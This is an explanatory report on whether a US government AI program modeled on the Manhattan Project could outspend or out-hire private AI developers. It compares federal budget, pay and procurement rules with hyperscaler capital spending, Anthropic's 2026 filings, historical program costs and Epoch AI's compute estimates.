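# Whether a US government program could outspend or out-staff private AI developers

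## Background: how AI companies and the US government raise money, hire and buy

Private companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the best current capability. They raise their own money, hire their own researchers and decide what to build. The federal government pays for research, buys finished products and sets some of the rules. Since 2024, several writers and officials have predicted or urged a national program in which the government would lead the work itself, as it led the building of the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Whether it could do so depends largely on budget law, civil-service pay and purchasing rules.

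### Origins of the proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had moved into AI investing, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), he thought it plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and expected superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) by the end of the decade. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028.

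A government AI program need not nationalize the companies, that is, transfer their ownership to the state. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to defense contracting, with cloud companies, AI developers and the government in a joint venture, and he compared it to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Boeing's B-29 bomber, he notes, cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. He does not think officials would be better at building AI. "I am under no illusions about the government," he writes. He worries that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies and that commercial rivalry would push developers past safety problems that should make them stop. He also thinks no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon. On these grounds he argues for state control, while assuming that the companies have the know-how.

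Aschenbrenner's own history of the bomb shows how slowly a government program can start. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. A British report of March 1941 concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored it for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner takes this as evidence that the government does eventually act, though late. But the delay lasted more than two years, which is a long time in a field where the leading model changes every few months.

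By November 2024 the proposal had official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) opened its list of recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and all twelve members voted for the report. The recommendation included no dollar figure. The Commission, too, meant to work through the companies. It asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating on the goods that AI development needs. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any lower-rated or commercial ones. DX is the highest rating under the Defense Production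 Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize government orders and direct industrial capacity for national defense.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright then took up the phrase, saying "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project" on February 28, 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He was speaking at a joint session of more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch. He also called for a "Manhattan Project 2" that day, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. In July he wrote on X that the AI race "is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported. Later that year his department took charge of the Genesis Mission, a federal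 program of AI for science.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, found the comparison of AI to the nuclear program "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric and policy debate. But Aschenbrenner's forecasts that the leading companies would merge and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars had not come true by May 21, 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of that date. The review found that most of his technical forecasts were on track or had come true. His forecasts run to 2028, so the political ones could still come true.

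### Objections to a crash program

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view of AI on which the proposal rests. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that new methods change an economy only after people have built products on them and organizations have rearranged their work. Electric generators produced little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the new power source. They say the argument holds however fast the methods improve, so better models alone do not refute it. If they are right, a state program to train stronger models would speed up a stage that is not the bottleneck. An essay in Lawfare, a publication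 on law and national security, makes the same complaint against treating AGI as a "wonder weapon", on the grounds that the country that applies the technology best gains most from it.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the same two authors with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, also gives reasons to doubt that a government could keep a lead it had paid for. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. The paper argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that a rival state can match the best models within months. Many people would dispute that AI lacks a physical bottleneck, because advanced chips are scarce, few firms can make them, and the largest clusters are hard to hide.

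*AGI is not a milestone*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose makers had a target that anyone could observe. Nobody can tell on the day a model is released whether it counts as AGI, because its effects depend on how people go on to use it. This matters for a public program because a contract needs some description of the thing to be delivered.

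A related argument concerns why electricity never got a Manhattan Project. Electricity was powerful, spread fast and became essential to modern armies, yet private firms developed most of it and the military became one customer among many. Steel and computing developed in much the same way. A state can usually protect a weapon by guarding the last few steps of its production. A rival with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. The argument applies to AI if a trained model is a similar raw input, which becomes a weapon only after much secret work. It fails if the model can already do the dangerous things, because whoever steals the file then has nearly everything they need.

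In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have hobbled the federal government, and that this makes it tempting to issue unilateral orders to companies, including under the Defense Production Act. The executive can issue such orders alone, but a crash program would need Congress to legislate and fund it, and agencies to cooperate.

### What a frontier developer buys and how it pays

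AI developers' largest purchase is compute, the processing power used to train models and run them for customers. The same chips can often do either job. The chips need heavily cooled buildings and so much electricity that a local grid may take years to supply it. Aschenbrenner described companies in 2024 scrambling for every power contract left in the decade and every electrical transformer they could find. Any newcomer, including a government agency, joins the same queue for power and equipment.

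Developers also spend money on data and staff. They license text and images, pay specialists to write and grade examples, and build practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Their research staffs are small relative to the budgets they direct, and rival companies constantly try to hire them away. Much of the pay on offer is stock-based compensation, meaning shares or rights to shares that the employee usually receives over several years. This gives employees a reason to stay and lets a company offer high pay without having the cash.

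An AI developer can get money in several ways at once. It sells subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models. It sells shares to investors, who accept losses now in the hope of profits later. It or its partners borrow against future revenue or the data centers. By 2024, Aschenbrenner already expected the first corporate bond sale worth many hundreds of billions of dollars, as noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024).

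AI developers can also rent computing capacity. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data-center fleets (here Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta), can pay for construction with profits from older businesses, and several of them lease capacity to AI developers. Some also invest in the developers they supply. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic and provide it with compute. Renting complicates comparisons with a federal budget because the hyperscaler records the building and chips as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on lasting assets, while the developer records the rent as a running cost. Adding the two together counts part of the spending on the same computers twice.

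All these routes let companies decide quickly. A board can approve a data center in one meeting and sign contracts for several years of supply. If demand is lower than expected, shareholders and lenders bear the loss.

### How Congress provides money

A federal agency starts planning much earlier, about a year and a half before the government's fiscal year begins in October. An official who drafted a new AI program in the spring of 2026 would have been working on the budget for the fiscal year starting in October 2027. The White House budget office cuts and combines the agencies' plans, and the president sends the result to Congress as a nonbinding request. The request is due by law in early February but often arrives later.

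Congress then uses two separate kinds of law. An authorization creates a program and often names a sum that it may receive, but it provides no money, and Congress regularly authorizes far more than it later provides. An appropriation lets an agency commit money for a stated purpose, usually for one fiscal year, though research and construction money often lasts longer. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, which is why the Commission requested multiyear contracting authority. Without special permission, an agency with one year's money cannot promise a chipmaker three years of orders, while a company can simply sign the contract.

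Congress did not finish all its regular appropriations bills on time in any year from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2026. When the bills aren't finished by October, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at roughly last year's funding and generally bars new programs. A new AI laboratory could therefore wait months for permission to begin, even with the support of the president and both parties. If Congress doesn't pass a stopgap either, much of the government shuts down.

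One faster way for Congress to provide money is reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Congress used it in July 2025 to add roughly $150 billion for defense. Reconciliation suits a party that controls both chambers. Its rules exclude provisions without a real effect on the budget, so Congress can more easily use it to fund a program than to give the program legal powers.

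Emergency appropriations can move faster still, and they are Aschenbrenner's main precedent. In March 2020, within weeks of the first widespread alarm about Covid, Congress approved sums worth more than a tenth of the country's annual output. This shows that Congress can approve trillions of dollars in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that the government can build things quickly. Much of the Covid money went out as payments to households, unemployment benefits and loans through existing banks, none of which required waiting for equipment such as electrical transformers.

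An appropriation also goes through several steps before it is paid out. The budget office releases the money to the agency in portions, the agency commits it by signing a contract, and the Treasury pays as the work proceeds. The headline figure for a federal program may therefore be paid out over five years or more, while a company's capex for a quarter is mostly for things it has already bought or built.

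### How agencies buy and hire

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that covers competition, pricing and protests by losing bidders. In a large purchase, the agency studies the market, publishes its requirements and scoring criteria, then collects and scores proposals. A losing bidder may protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which has up to 100 days to rule. Work on the contract normally stops until the ruling, and a bidder who loses the protest can still go to court. The rules guard against favoritism and waste. They also require an agency to describe what it wants well before delivery, which is difficult when the best chip on the market may change in the meantime.

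Agencies can skip competition when the need is urgent or only one supplier can meet it. Some agencies, including the Pentagon and the Energy Department, may also sign other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Both options shorten the procedure, but Congress must still appropriate the money.

Federal law caps salaries on the General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale, at a little under $200,000 a year, including allowances for expensive cities. Special pay authorities allow higher salaries for some posts, but none of them lets an agency offer equity. A recruit may also have to give up shares they already own, because federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect a company whose stock they hold. For a researcher whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI developer, giving them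 up could cost far more than the cut in salary.

National laboratories can pay scientists outside the federal pay scale. They are federally funded research centers, usually owned by the Department of Energy and run by a contractor. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle, runs Oak Ridge. The laboratory's scientists work for UT-Battelle and are not civil servants, so the General Schedule does not apply to them. The contractor sets their salaries within limits that the department approves, and the department reimburses it. This arrangement began with the Manhattan Project, when the army hired universities and industrial firms to run its sites. Laboratories can pay more and hire faster than agencies can, but they still depend on appropriations and cannot offer stock.

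### What it would mean for the state to lead

The claim that the government could lead AI development may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

People who say a government program could outspend private AI developers may mean that it could spend more money. The United States can borrow more than any company can, so the limit is political, set by how much Congress would vote and for how many years in a row. Or they may mean that the program could turn money into working computers while those computers are still worth having. A program could win the vote and still fail to do this if a continuing resolution, a bid protest or a shortage of grid connections delayed it.

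Even with a data center full of chips, a government would need people who know how to train a frontier model, and most of them already work for the AI companies. Pay is one obstacle to hiring them. A program like the one Aschenbrenner describes would add others, because it would require secrecy and vetting and would restrict staff's freedom to publish or leave.

The last possibility is for the government to take control of companies that already have the money, the machines and the people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that control comes in degrees, then considers the extreme case, a single project under the government's direct command. It suggests that the Defense Production Act might provide the authority, since the executive can use the act to make companies accept contracts that national defense requires. Aschenbrenner's joint venture and the Commission's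 contracts are milder forms of control. The government would not have to outbid private developers for chips or researchers at first, but it would need to keep the researchers from resigning and find out whether investors would keep paying for data centers they no longer controlled.

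## What private AI developers spend in 2026

How much a government would need to spend to outspend private AI developers depends on which spending is counted. The hyperscalers pay for most of the machines, the frontier developers rent many of them, and only part of the work done on them is research into better models. A single developer's research computing cost about $20 billion a year in early 2026, while the hyperscalers' whole construction program costs more than $700 billion.

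### The hyperscalers' capital expenditure

In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected their combined capex for the year to be $720 billion to $740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined capex for July to September at more than $210 billion. That was 84% more than a year earlier and close to what the four companies spent in all of 2024.

| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October | Capex, July to September | Change on the year |
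|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | about $45 billion (by subtraction) | |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | over $210 billion | +84% |

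These numbers come from Fitzgerald, who uses the companies' results and investor calls. The October forecasts match those in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The definitions vary a little. For example, Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes equipment on long leases, while Amazon's own forecast covers only cash spending.

The companies raised their spending plans by about $80 billion between January and July, then hardly changed them. Microsoft had the money but cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside firms were late in delivering data-center capacity. A government program waiting for the same capacity would have been delayed too, however large its appropriation.

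The companies have not yet given spending totals for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. A federal request drafted in the spring of 2026 to match that year's private spending would not bring in money until October 2027 because of the budget calendar, and by then the private figure might be more than a third higher.

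### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, before its initial public offering. The prospectus and its amendments show in unusual detail what a frontier developer earns, holds and owes.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous three months and only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculated that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which cost much more than capacity booked years ahead,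 and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. An agency with only one year's funding would be renting in the same expensive short-term market.

Anthropic has raised far more than it has used up. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion, including $15 billion that hyperscalers had pledged earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Customers were covering most of its running costs. In the first half of the year, its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. Its own capex was only $482 million (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), because it rents nearly all its computers.

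Anthropic has promised to pay much more in rent than it receives in revenue. Journalists who read the October prospectus arrived at different totals because some of them left out chip leases or deals that had not yet started. Forlini (2026) reported planned spending of up to $567 billion on compute, Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, and Mowshowitz estimated a total of roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic gave its own total as $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

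Anthropic might not have to pay about $213.8 billion of this total, which depends on conditions that it or its suppliers have yet to meet, or on contracts with a right to terminate, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem that cites Reuters and CNBC. The remaining $680 billion or so looks firm. Payments run for up to 20 years. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It expected to incur nearly half the total by the end of 2030, or around $100 billion a year.

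A contract's reported total can be much larger than the amount a developer is bound to pay. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in the Colossus data centers from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The three-year total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either side may end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage in SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any given time. Anthropic later signed more deals with SpaceX, and by October they came to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reported.

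The contract also shows that a developer short of computers can rent them from a rival, since SpaceX trains its own Grok models at the same sites. A federal program could try to rent computers too, but it would have to find an owner with spare capacity and outbid the developers who already rent it.

Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees by selling shares in November, less than four weeks after it published its prospectus. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 17 it planned to sell 825 million shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $58 billion to $64 billion. Demand was so strong that the sale closed three days later at 1,127 million shares and $83 each. That sale raised $93.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026), of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the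 rest. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares directly to seven firms: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The $83 price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in its own public offering in June.

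The speed is a little misleading, because Anthropic had spent months preparing and had submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus at the start of June. Even so, it increased the planned sale by about half in three days, without needing legislative approval.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had not sold shares to the public by then, and its figures are less detailed. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that it expected to end that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, well above Anthropic's rate. But Altman's numbers are a weaker guide than Anthropic's filed accounts, because he gave them in a social media post more than a year ago and did not separate binding contracts from looser plans.

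Adding the two developers' commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would count some of the money twice. For example, Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business, whose buildings and chips Alphabet reports as capex.

### How much of the capex goes to frontier research

The $720 billion to $740 billion covers everything the four companies build, and some of it has little to do with AI. The clearest case is Amazon, whose cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. Most of the other $27.6 billion went to businesses such as its warehouses and delivery network. Excluding Amazon's non-cloud spending lowers the four companies' total for the quarter to about $182 billion. The amount spent on AI is lower still, because cloud divisions also run ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority"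 of its capex went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, but none of the four companies separates AI from other computing in its forecast.

The forecasts also don't separate spending in the United States from spending abroad, where all four companies build data centers. If, for illustration, a third of their capex went to other countries, they would still spend at least $480 billion in the United States. Location matters less for chips than for land and power. A data center in Virginia and one in Ireland may both use chips made in Taiwan, and a federal program would compete with both for them.

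Spending on computers that serve customers is a larger deduction. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), so much of the company's new capacity goes to businesses that pay to use it. Meta told investors that its new AI assistant, Muse, takes a great deal of compute to run. A government that only wanted to develop stronger models would not need to buy these computers, but it would also have no customers to help pay for its machines.

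Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. By those figures, four-fifths went to research. The exact split is doubtful, because Forlini put the cost of all Anthropic's compute in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, when the company was much smaller. The two reports probably count different things.

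If the $9.7 billion figure for six months is right, Anthropic was spending about $19 billion a year on research compute. The hyperscalers' capex over the same six months was roughly $305 billion, so Anthropic spent about 3% as much. Five developers spending at Anthropic's rate would together spend about 16% as much. Research compute includes failed experiments, tests and the making of training data, so the final training runs for released models must account for only part of this spending.

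This estimate is rough, and it understates the first-year cost for a government that wants to own its computers, because a buyer pays the full price at the start while a renter pays only for the months of use. Alphabet said that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest to data centers that can last up to 40. A program that built its own site to match Anthropic's research capacity would have to pay for years of use in advance, so it would need considerably more than $19 billion in its first year, though still far less than the hyperscalers spend.

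Congress has funded programs of $20 billion a year before, and in early 2026 it could have funded one that matched a single developer's research spending. But private spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter, and several rivals are growing at the same time. A government program would have to match the hyperscalers' spending to control most of the country's AI computers and so prevent any company from overtaking it.

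### The limits of private finance

Private spending on this scale may not last, because the companies are running short of spare cash. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, so its free cash flow (the cash left after capex) was negative. A European Commission fine and the cost of stockpiling its own chips for sale made the shortfall worse. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt. Love and Alba (2026), in *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*, reported that its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it published the results. Its revenue was actually 25% higher than a year before.

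Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow for the quarter. Meta's capex equaled 54% of its $64.6 billion in revenue (Meta, 2026). Across all four companies, Fitzgerald found, free cash flow over the past 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right for a year or two, since all four companies have large established businesses and can borrow more. But they will increasingly depend on outside funders, who could decide to stop providing money.

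Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at the research firm Arete, expects the four to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses will generate in cash. Saxena (2026) reported the forecast in September in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. The forecast already looks low, because if it starts in 2026, that year's capex plus the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects for 2027 would account for almost all of the $1.8 trillion, leaving very little for 2028. The companies would then need to borrow more than Fontanelli expects, unless their income also grows faster.

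The companies would also struggle to cut spending quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, as well as $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. Anthropic is at greater risk because its income is less certain than its bills. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts he counted, whereas many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customer contracts covered only about $10.8 billion of its future revenue. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

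Some of AI developers' suppliers are also their investors, which adds another risk. Google, which also competes with Anthropic, bought more Anthropic shares in November. Anthropic is starting to equip data centers itself, and Forlini listed potential financing for them of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. These arrangements let a young company buy on credit that a bank might refuse. But if Anthropic's customers left, its suppliers could lose a large buyer and the value of their investment at the same time. Falling share prices would then make it harder for other developers to raise money.

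None of this shows that a crash is coming. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and the November proceeds left it with enough money to cover several years of payments at the 2026 rate. The risk is greater toward 2030, when the annual bills will be much larger and paying them will depend on revenue that does not yet exist.

### Whether a state could keep spending in a downturn

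A government does not need its AI spending to be profitable. Federal spending was about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, of which the Treasury borrowed about $1.8 trillion. Matching the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending would raise annual borrowing by around 40%. That would be extraordinary for one program, but the United States borrowed more for Covid relief in 2020. In a panic, investors also tend to sell company shares and buy Treasury bonds, so the government could probably still borrow if private AI developers could not. It might then buy chips and half-built data centers for much less than their owners had paid.

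The US government's ability to borrow would not guarantee that it kept funding AI. A recession cuts tax receipts and raises spending on unemployment benefits, so an AI program would have to compete with more urgent claims. Congress could also cancel the program partway through, as it did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Continued funding would depend largely on why private investors had stopped paying. If they had panicked about debt while the models kept improving, the case for public money would be strong. If customers had found the models disappointing, lawmakers would probably hear the same complaint from their constituents, and only a military argument would be likely to sustain the funding.

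A state therefore has a better chance of outspending private developers after a crash than during a boom like the one in 2026. It would need to act fairly soon, because the chips it bought cheaply would be aging. A program without an existing budget, staff or site might not be ready before private investors came back.

### Capex per day

The third-quarter figure is easier to compare with federal programs as a daily rate. July, August and September have 92 days in all:

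$210 billion ÷ 92 = about $2.3 billion a day, or $95 million an hour.

Excluding Amazon's capital spending outside its cloud division lowers this to about $2.0 billion a day. By comparison, Anthropic's research compute cost about $54 million a day in the first half of the year, and its original contract with SpaceX costs $41 million a day.

At their combined capex rate of $2.3 billion a day, the four hyperscalers would spend the equivalent of a $1 billion federal program in less than half a day. They would take about 65 days to spend the roughly $150 billion that Congress added for defense in July 2025, which is to be spent over several years.

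## What a program the size of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would buy

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion at the time, about as much as the four hyperscalers now spend on capex in a day. Adjusted for inflation, it cost about as much as they spend in two weeks. But the American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, so the project took a larger share of it than the same inflation-adjusted sum would today. Writers estimating the size of a comparable AI program therefore usually apply the project's peak annual spending, as a share of GDP, to today's economy. That gives about $130 billion a year for a program of Manhattan size, and about $260 billion for one the size of NASA at the height of Apollo.

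### The cost of the bomb and the Moon landings

In 2009, when some policymakers wanted a crash program for energy, the Congressional Research Service looked at what earlier crash programs had cost. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the first two, both successes, with the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
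|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Prices have risen by about half since 2008, which puts the Manhattan Project at roughly $33 billion in 2026 dollars and Apollo at roughly $150 billion. The Service dates the Manhattan peak to 1946, but its figures for that peak, 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, fit the war years better, when federal spending was about 40% of GDP. Apollo's funding peaked in 1966, at $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion.

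The first cost estimate for the bomb was about $148 million, and the final cost was 15 times as much. Congress hardly noticed, since the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Service calls a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. The government could not hide a program costing $130 billion a year that way now, and a fifteenfold overrun would cost more than the entire defense budget.

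Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project were employed by private companies. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in the summer of 1944, and construction workers and plant operators far outnumbered scientists. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Apollo relied on contractors even more. About 410,000 people worked on NASA's programs in 1965, and fewer than one in ten were NASA employees. A government AI program on either model would pay private companies to do most of the work.

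### Why the money went so far

The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb, and few others wanted the materials needed to make one. When the Army looked for uranium in 1942, it found about 1,200 tons of rich ore in a warehouse on Staten Island, where a Belgian mining executive had stored it two years earlier. The physicists came largely from universities whose peacetime research had stopped, and no company was offering them shares to work elsewhere.

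The Manhattan Project had to compete with the rest of the war effort for steel, copper and skilled labor. General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, obtained the right to rate urgent orders AAA, the highest wartime priority, which put them ahead of tanks and ships. When the magnets at Oak Ridge needed more copper than the Army could get, the Treasury lent the project over 14,000 tons of silver to use instead.

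Apollo had a DX rating, the same top priority that the U.S.-China Commission proposed for AI in 2024. It was also a dominant customer in new markets. In 1963 the Apollo guidance computer used about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States, and the chip industry's early growth came partly from those orders. Aerospace companies already depended on military contracts, so NASA competed mostly with the Air Force for their engineers.

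A federal AI program would enter the market late, though this was not obvious as recently as 2020. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) applied the 0.4% peak share to the economy of the time and got about $80 billion a year. They thought a project on that scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and within reach of only a few rich states. No AI laboratory then had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Six years later, the four hyperscalers' capex is about nine times that $80 billion.

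### Epoch AI's estimate

The most careful estimate of how much computing power a historical budget would buy comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) define such a project as one that the US government starts, that combines private AI resources, and that spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assume the money and political support exist and ask what physical limits would remain.

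They take 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, or $122 billion a year in 2025, and 0.8% for the Apollo era, or $244 billion. The second figure is twice the Congressional Research Service's because it covers all of NASA. Then they ask how large a single training run the larger sum could support after three years of buying:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

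The 0.8 leaves a fifth of the money for things other than hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. It comes to 3.99, so three years of spending buys almost as much hardware as four years would at 2025 prices. Nvidia's H100 chip performed about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it cost, so the whole purchase has a peak speed of about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. The program runs everything for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 accounts for chips in a large training run spending much of their time waiting for data and doing only about 40% of the arithmetic they could. The final 2 allows for a less precise number format that roughly doubles the speed.

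Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Berg and Ho describe their result as about 10,000 times larger, but 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is closer to 6,000 times larger. The factor of 10,000 matches their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also about 500 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run known in mid-2025.

Berg and Ho's second method starts from the country's AI hardware rather than a federal budget. They estimate that the AI hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and project from Nvidia's sales that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. That would give the country the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They calculate that a 100-day run using all of them would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This figure may be somewhat high, because the same hardware would give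 about 1.8 × 10²⁹ with the first method's utilization and number format. In an earlier report, Epoch had examined whether ordinary growth could reach 3 × 10²⁹ by the end of the decade. Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could reach it by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of trend.

Berg and Ho estimate that the program would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. This estimate depends heavily on future chips being more efficient. If the chips consumed as much power as H100s, 27 million of them would draw about 38 GW, including an extra tenth for cooling and other overheads. Much of the difference comes from Berg and Ho's assumption that efficiency improves by 40% a year. They also list the 40% utilization among their power assumptions. If they reduced the electricity estimate to match, 7.4 GW is too low, because a chip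 waiting for data still draws much of its full power.

### How much of the gain comes from money

The first method's $244 billion a year is almost the same as the $230 billion that private buyers were going to spend anyway. A government that pooled the country's AI chips in one project would get a giant training run without buying many more, because nobody else could use the chips during the run.

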